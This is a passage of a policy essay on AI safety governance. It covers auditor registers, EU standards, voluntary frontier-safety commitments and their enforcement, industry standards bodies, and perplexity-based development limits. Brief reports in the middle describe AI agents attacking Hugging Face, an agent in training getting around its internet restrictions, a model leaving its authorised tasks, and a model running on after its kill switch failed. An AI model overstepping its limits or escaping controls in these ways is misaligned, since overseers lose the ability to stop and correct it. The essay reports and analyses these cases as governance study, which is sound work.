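AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of auditors by January 2029, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or accept work where another interest would impair their independence. People can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the requirements because their profession already regulates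 them.

Neither law fills the gap in SB 53. SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit to release a model. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework. California will therefore regulate AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to use them. Illinois will require audits a year before California's register has to open.

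The laws also depend on methods that barely exist. At a hearing on AB 1405, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to the news site Citizen Portal. Businesses may have other reasons to object to audits, but the lack of standards is a real problem. An auditor can't give a useful opinion on a cyber test if nobody agrees how many attempts the model should have had. The final text of AB 1405 allows two more years for the register than an earlier version, which set the deadline at January 2027. The legislature has fixed dates for the auditors without setting any for the standards they will need.

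### Who sits on the committees and who can read the drafts

Charities and small firms often can't afford to send staff to years of standards meetings, as large companies can. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the AI committee. It asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants reveal their clients.

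The Commission's reply cites a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. This is evidence against a simple claim of industry control, but it is limited, because a consultant may call himself independent while working for a developer, and each group's share of the experts doesn't show who writes the text. The Commission has no official statistics on affiliations. Its officials can see which national body appointed an expert, but not who pays them.

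Industry also has a good reason to take part, because the engineers who build these systems know which requirements they can test, and a standard written without them could be impossible to follow. The committee has tried to balance industry's influence. Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner or liaison organisations in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer group ANEC. These organisations can comment on drafts. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

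Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether such groups had much effect. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which aims to bring more people into the work, says that all ongoing projects are confidential. For a long time, experts who wanted to follow every draft needed inside access to committee meetings, according to a post on the AI Standards Hub, a British information service. The post's writer has built a free website that tracks the drafts. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) also describes the state of the drafts, and reports on interviews with 23 organisations about how companies, especially start-ups and small firms, were dealing with them.

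Readers may have to pay for a finished standard. The German standards body DIN (2026) sells its edition of EN 18286 from €149.80. At that price, ten standards would cost about €1,500, which is trivial for a large developer but enough to put off a student or a small charity. Standards bodies say that sales help fund their work.

In March 2024, the EU's highest court weakened the case for the paywall by ruling that the public interest required the Commission to disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts the ruling but says it applies only once a standard has been cited. Anyone should therefore be able to request access to EN 18286 now, but people affected by the other standards can't use the ruling to follow the drafting while their comments could still change the text. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to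 make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Value judgements and legal shields

Some decisions in a technical standard are political. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 5% of suitable men and 8% of suitable women. Engineers can measure the difference, but they can't determine from their expertise whether three percentage points are acceptable. In a statement reprinted in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the Ombudswoman's office similarly says that the standards bodies must make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

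Committees can avoid such value judgements by requiring each company to set and justify its own limit, but this makes the standard less useful. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, requirements should be clear, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and have tests that others can repeat. Meeting these criteria more closely requires the committee to make more value judgements.

In a letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) accepted that fundamental rights are a new challenge for product standards. It added that many more rights experts were taking part than in work on other product safety laws. The European Parliament or a member state can also formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it. This gives elected bodies a real check, but they have to understand a long technical text well enough to find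 the political decision in it.

A weak standard can also protect a company that causes harm, because under the presumption of conformity the regulator must prove that the company broke the law. Supporters of the presumption answer that companies need to know in advance what will satisfy the law, and that few would pay to meet a demanding standard if it brought them no legal benefit. Both arguments are sound, so better standards should give companies stronger protection.

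California's legislature weakened SB 813's protection for AI developers as the bill advanced. The March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application that a state-approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill instead presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm.

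The final version of SB 813 is easier to defend while audit methods are so immature. A court can give weight to a careful audit and very little to a superficial one, and an injured person doesn't have to overcome a presumption based on a poor test. But developers get less certainty, and since the bill doesn't require them to hire an auditor, some may decide a voluntary audit isn't worth the cost.

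## What voluntary commitments have delivered

The safety frameworks that California now enforces began as voluntary promises. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen developers meeting in Seoul promised to publish frameworks. Four more developers made the same promise later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only six of those frameworks combine danger thresholds with rules for halting both development and release, which is the core of what the companies promised.

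### From a promise to a decision

A public safety commitment is meant to lead to a decision about a particular model. OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons, which METR quotes, show the steps in between.

| Step | What the developer does | In OpenAI's case |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Tells the public that it won't develop or release a model whose risks it can't contain | Signed the Seoul commitments |
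| Framework | Publishes danger levels and the safeguards each one requires | "High" if a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat; "Critical" if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |
| Test | Measures the model against those levels | Runs tests meant to bring out the model's full ability |
| Response | Does what the framework prescribes | At "High", no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |

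Anyone can check the promise and the framework by reading them, but outsiders see little of the test and the response because the developer usually runs the tests and its managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

Loose wording can also weaken a framework before anyone runs a test. Meta's thresholds depend on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, which leaves room to argue that a model is under the threshold if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. That argument gets easier to make as dangerous help becomes more widely available. OpenAI instead compares its model's help with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline stays fixed.

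### Who kept the Seoul promise

The first sixteen signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework before the French AI summit of early 2025, explaining which severe risks it would consider "intolerable". In the most extreme circumstances, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set their own risk thresholds, with advice from others, including their home governments where appropriate.

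Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additional signatories on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit and close to the deadline for meeting the commitments. On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) reported that a majority of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every component. This test is demanding because a company could publish a framework and still fail it. METR's later list of companies with frameworks includes Meta and xAI but not Mistral AI.

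Nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai). The other five were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute, based on a comparison of the list of signatories with METR's list.

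A missing framework matters more at a company that trains frontier models, but governments penalized none of the eight. Governments evidently still invite companies that have missed one commitment to make others. Mistral AI later signed the EU's code of practice and, in November 2026, the Paris Call.

### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve published frameworks element by element. The last row of the table combines its lists.

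| What the framework contains | Number of companies | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that aim to bring out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Thresholds and both kinds of halting condition | 6 | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

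Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories had named capability thresholds. The six with the full combination were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

METR's table records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. For instance, xAI gets credit for having thresholds, but its framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is still developing. That is a fair reason, but outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed a qualitative threshold.

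In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos (2025) tried to measure how strong these frameworks are. They graded the same number of frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

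Nuclear power is a harsh comparison for a young industry, and the three researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. A more telling figure is 54%, the score a hypothetical company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. That is three times the median, so most developers could improve a lot by adopting practices that others already follow. The exact percentages depend on how the researchers weighted their criteria, but different weights would be unlikely to close a gap that large.

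They also found the commitments so vague that a reader often couldn't predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Garfinkel's expectation was therefore only partly right, because the frameworks let outsiders rank companies' documents but are much less useful for judging what the companies do.

### The White House commitments

Companies' conduct has been checked more closely against an earlier set of promises. Seven companies made eight commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments cover adversarial testing, information sharing, protection of model weights, rewards for people who report flaws, marking of AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. President Trump later revoked Biden's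 executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Disagreement on about a quarter of the scores is high for yes-or-no questions, and the team attributed much of it to the vague wording of the commitments.

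The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum's members are among the largest developers and may have had better practices before they joined, so the difference doesn't show that joining improves a company's conduct.

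Some of the high scores mean little. The best average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%. All sixteen companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by NIST. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the American AI institute access to their models.

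Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company scored above 66.7%, and with eleven zeros the average can't exceed about 21%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have strong security that it prefers not to describe. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof. But for every indicator on weight security, at least one company had published something, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their model weights easier to steal.

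### What public evidence misses

A company can also get a good score for things it would have done anyway. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which they already had reason to do because it advertises their products. To find out whether the commitments changed anything, a researcher would need to know how the companies would have behaved without them. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report what they did to fulfil a promise six months after making it.

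The public record can also understate what voluntary commitments have delivered. If a developer tests a model, finds that it could help someone make a weapon, and spends three months fixing it before telling anyone that the model exists, the commitment has worked but there is no public record of it. Developers have some incentive to publicise such cases, but they may not want competitors to know what went wrong.

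Outsiders can't resolve this by reading more documents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the British House of Commons, lists ten gaps, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of legal powers to get access to models. Without those powers, government institutes depend on what companies agree to show them.

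### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic, whose framework had scored highest in 2025, weakened its most demanding promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Semafor reported that under the new policy, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and on reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

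Anthropic defends the change by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one falls behind in the research needed to make advanced models safe. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and that they wouldn't stop if it did, and a company is badly placed to judge such assumptions about itself.

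Critics reply that the pledge now lapses when it is most needed. A developer with a comfortable lead can pause without losing it, and the temptation to release a dangerous model is strongest when a competitor is close behind. If two evenly matched developers both adopted Anthropic's condition, neither would have to pause, even if both would prefer that everyone did. The critics seem right about this weakness, but Anthropic may also be right that a single company can't solve the problem, which is an argument for a rule that also binds its competitors.

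The Seoul text has no exception for competition, so Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with a plain reading. But because signatories choose their own thresholds, a company under pressure could keep the pledge and quietly raise its threshold. Anthropic at least changed its policy publicly. METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development predates the change and includes Anthropic based on its old policy.

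### The pauses of 2026

Developers did pause some of their work that summer, mainly in response to incidents. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause covered other training, testing and tool use for the company's most capable models.

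OpenAI then cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. The cancellation is probably the best evidence so far that a developer will accept a real cost for safety, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model and gave up the revenue from releasing it.

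It is less clear that earlier promises were the reason. A company has strong commercial motives not to sell an agent that might break into its customers' systems. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument in September, saying that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. He is right about dangers that customers would blame on the developer, but the incentive is weaker when the harm falls on strangers or can't easily be traced, as with a model that helps someone plan an attack.

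A pause also requires control over the model, so a framework that prescribes shutdown is of little use if the developer hasn't tested the kill switch. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it manually.

No outsider confirmed how complete these pauses were. As a remedy, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to developers to verify safety measures. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

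Permanent access would be a considerable improvement on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended on a confidentiality agreement and covered only that model. An evaluator working inside the company could examine training and internal use, where most of the year's incidents began, and could confirm that a pause was real. But if the pledge lets the developer choose the evaluators, pay them and approve what they publish, the public may learn little more than before. Elon Musk suggested instead that competing developers test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and to learn one another's secrets.

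### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as a form of industry self-regulation with four layers of oversight. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

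The external auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to check on companies. The Accord also includes Meta and xAI, which had stayed out of arrangements such as the Hiroshima reporting pledges. They may find it easier to accept a voluntary text backed by a president who opposes broad restrictions.

Signing the Accord doesn't seem to require much worry about AI. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called predictions of disaster "irresponsible", and Trump had called warnings about AI "hoaxes", according to Geo News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A signatory that doubts the danger might still carry out the Accord in full, but it would have less reason to if doing so became expensive.

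Auditors working under the Accord, like those in Illinois, will have no agreed standard to audit against. The companies promised to establish safety standards and best practices, and three were already discussing an organisation that could write them.

### A standards body run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for the United States to create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the work needs expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

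The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the industry, but the law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join it, so they can't leave to avoid its rules and carry on trading. It can fine or expel members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

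The developers' version would start without that authority. The Information reported in late September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up the body without government oversight and to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays the report but has not verified it. Other reports it cites say the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

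The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, neither they nor any major news outlet had confirmed that it existed.

Even without penalties, such a body could help standardise definitions. On 21 September, OpenAI proposed ways to track misalignment, which means a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. At present, companies' figures on this would be hard to compare. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. A developer that barely monitors its agents would find far fewer incidents and could look safer. A common rule on what to count and how closely to monitor would reduce that advantage.

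### Pachocki's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree not to go beyond certain levels until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman endorsed the idea. Unlike most frameworks, it would stop everybody at the same point, which answers Anthropic's worry about pausing alone.

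Perplexity comes from the probability a model gives to each token that actually appears in a text. Researchers usually work with its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one, p₂ to the second, and so on. A model that was always certain and right would score zero. Lower scores are better, so a shared limit would be a minimum score that developers agreed not to go below. OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, and skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged as it fell, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

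Unlike the EU's compute threshold, perplexity captures gains from more efficient training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who was unsure that perplexity is the right measure for setting a pace but considered it much better than compute alone. OpenAI gave something up by publishing the figures, since they show competitors how far it has got.

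Comparing companies would take more work. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and one reason is that models can split the same text into different tokens. Suppose two models each give the word "hospital" a probability of 1 in 16. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity on it is 16. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, so its perplexity is 4. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the word equally well. Developers could fix this by calculating the score per character on the same text, but they would also have to keep that text out of every model's training data.

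Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. The score is also an incomplete measure for safety purposes because it describes the base model, before the later training and tools that turn it into an agent. A developer that had reached the limit could stop improving its base model and still build a much more capable agent from it, just as a developer can use extra inference to get around a limit on training compute. Pachocki may have this problem in mind, since he wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

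Pachocki has not said what the first limit should be or when it should apply. The condition for going beyond it is also vague. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that one milestone he has in mind is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out. It adds, citing Reuters, that the proposal doesn't settle how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. Those details will be needed soon if Pachocki is right that AI could start to drive fundamental advances in its own training methods in 2027.

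### Antitrust, small rivals and the new Congress

Competition law restricts what rivals may agree with each other, so shared limits also carry a legal risk, which may be greater for commitments that do more for safety. Companies can fairly easily defend an agreement on how to test a model, since each remains free to decide what to sell. An agreement not to develop or release models beyond a certain level is much harder to defend, because it limits what customers can buy and because companies might make the same agreement just to save money.

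Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce federal competition law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. His suspicion is reasonable, but without any waiver, cautious lawyers may advise developers against even useful agreements. A waiver could be limited to test methods and incident reports, with a government official present when companies discuss limits on development.

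Aidan Gomez of Cohere made the accusation more bluntly, saying that the dominant American developers were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He sees the dispute as being about who writes the rules and "whose interests the rules are protecting", CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports. Gomez also has an interest in the outcome, since Cohere's framework came last in the ranking by Schaffelder and colleagues, and stricter standards would probably require more changes from Cohere than from Anthropic. He may still be right, because three large companies could write a test that costs $5 million to run and hardly notice the expense, while a small developer may be unable to release its model. The standards body could reduce this problem by applying its strictest tests only to the most capable models and by giving smaller developers votes on the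 rules.

The main argument for going ahead with an industry body anyway is that Congress may take a long time to legislate. In *United States*, the Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam lists bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports and pre-release evaluations, and none has become law. An industry body could start testing within months and give legislators working methods to copy.

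Senator Bernie Sanders objects to relying on a voluntary body and calls for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, who welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 as a Meta executive, is also a recent critic. Critics worry partly that companies will use a voluntary body to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. The Seoul commitments give them reason to worry, because eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline for the easiest part, publishing a document, by at least nine months.

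Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, while the companies were still planning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* predicts renewed efforts to pass AI safety rules and a possible clash with Trump. The new Congress meets in January 2027, about when the companies hoped to launch their authority. They originally wanted federal oversight of the authority, so they would have little ground to object if Congress added it.

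## What gives a non-binding standard force

A company or government has reason to follow a non-binding standard when ignoring the standard is likely to leave it worse off than complying would. The consequences can come from outside the standard. For example, a customer may refuse to buy, a court may award damages, or foreign banks may grow wary of a country. But these consequences depend on someone noticing the failure to comply.

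### Two developers and a safeguard

This hypothetical example shows how detection and penalties work together. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard, such as an extra month of testing before every release. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, in arbitrary units.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
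| A drops it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets one unit more by dropping the safeguard, whatever B does. If B keeps it, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B drops it, A gets 1 instead of 0. B is in the same position. Both therefore drop the safeguard and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept it.

Now suppose a regulator catches anyone who drops the safeguard with probability p and imposes a penalty F. Dropping it then costs pF on average. If B keeps the safeguard, A does better by keeping it when 3 > 4 − pF. If B drops it, A does better by keeping it when 0 > 1 − pF. Both conditions come to the same thing:

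pF > 1

If the penalty for a violation is 10 but the regulator catches only one violation in twenty, the average penalty per violation is 0.5, and both developers still drop the safeguard. Catching one in five raises the average to 2, which is enough to deter them. A penalty of 0.5 fails even if the regulator catches every violation. The Hiroshima reporting framework is weak on both detection and penalties, since OECD staff don't check the answers and the worst consequence is removal from a public list.

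Real penalties can be small compared with what a company gains by breaking the rules. If dropping a safeguard earned a developer an extra $200 million, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation would not outweigh the gain, even if the developer were certain to be caught. A bill in Congress would allow a penalty of $1 million a day, which would outweigh the gain after 200 days. If the regulator had only an even chance of catching the developer, the expected penalty would outweigh the gain after 400 days.

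The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only A faces it, A keeps the safeguard and gets 0 while B drops it and gets 4, so A is worse off than with no rule. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to want a law that also binds its rivals. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports one such endorsement, though the suspicion of "moat digging" applies here too.

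The example leaves out reputation and the fact that developers face the same choice repeatedly, both of which make keeping the safeguard more attractive. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as dropping the safeguard, which is doubtful while testing methods are unsettled.

### Where a penalty can come from

Government purchasing, or public procurement, is the simplest way to give a non-binding standard force, because a government can set conditions as a customer. NIST's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary for most companies, but the US Defense Department makes contractors follow it when they handle certain sensitive information. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its compliance. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the US Justice Department's claims. The contract gave the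 government grounds to seek a penalty, but the government would have learned little about the company's compliance from the score it reported.

The US government has already set procurement conditions for language models, though for a different purpose. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Requiring tests for dangerous capabilities would apply safety standards much more directly. States could require them too, since the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on frontier AI, would preserve their procurement rules, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

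A court can also use a voluntary standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No statute required the radios, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a widely recommended test could be negligent even if its competitors skipped it too.

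Families have brought negligence claims against AI developers over harm to individual users. In August 2025, for example, the parents of a teenager sued OpenAI over their son's death. For catastrophic risks, using safety standards to define reasonable care is still mostly a proposal. The approach is limited because courts usually act after the harm, and the damage from a major disaster could exceed everything the developer owns.

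Insurers can demand precautions earlier. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy after its customer, International Control Services, suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The customer agreed to the cancellation. In 2025 a start-up called AIUC began offering insurance for AI agents, tied to its own standard and audits. This insurance covers ordinary business losses from agents better than it covers a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, because insurers have no record of such losses to use in setting a price.

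China already makes access to its market depend on tests of AI models. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register. In 2024, guidance from the country's cybersecurity standards committee added details, including that a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it is not supposed to answer. The rules show that a government can quickly make market access depend on a technical document, but they largely control content, including political content.

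Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The EU uses a milder method for high-risk systems, giving products that follow a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity.

The last route is for a regulator to hold a company to its own promises. In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused GeoCities, a web-hosting company, of misleading customers about how it used their personal information, and GeoCities settled. The United States had no general privacy law, but the FTC could act because it enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. It has since used the same power on AI marketing, for instance against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

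California's SB 53 applies this idea to frontier developers by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with their safety frameworks. However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A framework that describes tests the developer "may" run is hard to violate, and a developer that publishes nothing has made no false statement. This approach therefore works best alongside a duty to publish.

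### When governments review one another

Governments can also put pressure on one another. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, officials from two countries examine a third, which can't on its own block the report. In 2006, Britain dropped an investigation into an arms company's dealings with Saudi Arabia. The reviewers then criticised Britain's outdated bribery laws, and Parliament passed a new act in 2010. British law reformers had wanted a change for years, so the reviews were only part of the reason for the act.

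The former OECD official writing in IPS Journal points to another useful feature, "functional equivalence", which lets countries use different legal methods if the results are comparable. An AI standard would need the same flexibility, because Japan and the EU, for example, supervise developers very differently. But the Anti-Bribery Convention is a binding treaty about a reasonably clear offence. Governments have no comparable treaty on how developers should test frontier models, and no agreed criteria that reviewers could use to judge a country.

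The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, issues recommendations that no court can enforce. It publishes a list of countries with weak controls, known as the grey list. The FATF added South Africa in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after the country completed a 22-point plan. Banks and investors read the list, so a listing can hurt a country financially without governments having to vote for a penalty each time. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold estimated that a listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP.

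In AI, the suppliers of chips and data centres could fill the role that banks do, because developers need both and only a few firms supply them at the necessary scale. If an AI body published a list of developers that refused testing, those suppliers could demand improvements. However, several of them also invest in the leading developers or build frontier models themselves, so they would have much less reason to act than a bank with one risky foreign customer among thousands. A list of countries would be even more awkward, since the United States and China would have to appear on it if they didn't meet the standard.

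The third comparison is the OECD's global minimum tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. If a company's home country taxed it less than that, other countries could collect the difference, so the home country gained little by staying out of the agreement. In the example of the two developers, other countries would impose the penalty on whichever developer dropped the safeguard.

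President Trump withdrew American support for the OECD's global minimum tax in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. The G7 agreed that June to exempt groups based in the United States from the main rules for collecting the shortfall when a company pays less than the minimum, and the wider membership accepted an exemption in January 2026. Many countries still apply the tax, and American companies still owe other countries' domestic minimum taxes, so IPS Journal goes too far in describing the effort as having "unravelled". But the countries that could penalise a non-participant chose not to penalise the United States.

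This is the least encouraging comparison for AI, because an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers. Without American consent, the EU can still fine those developers for what they sell in Europe, just as it could have collected the tax. But the American government could threaten retaliation again.

### Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

In the two-developer calculation, independent evaluators raise p. They need to see how a developer trains a model and uses it internally, and they need records, staff to question, and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The embedded-evaluator pledges of September 2026 could provide some of this access, but only while the companies keep them.

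The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make such access a legal duty. "Large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years, would need an annual compliance audit. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also need a government-licensed independent verification organisation, or verifier.

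| | Compliance auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
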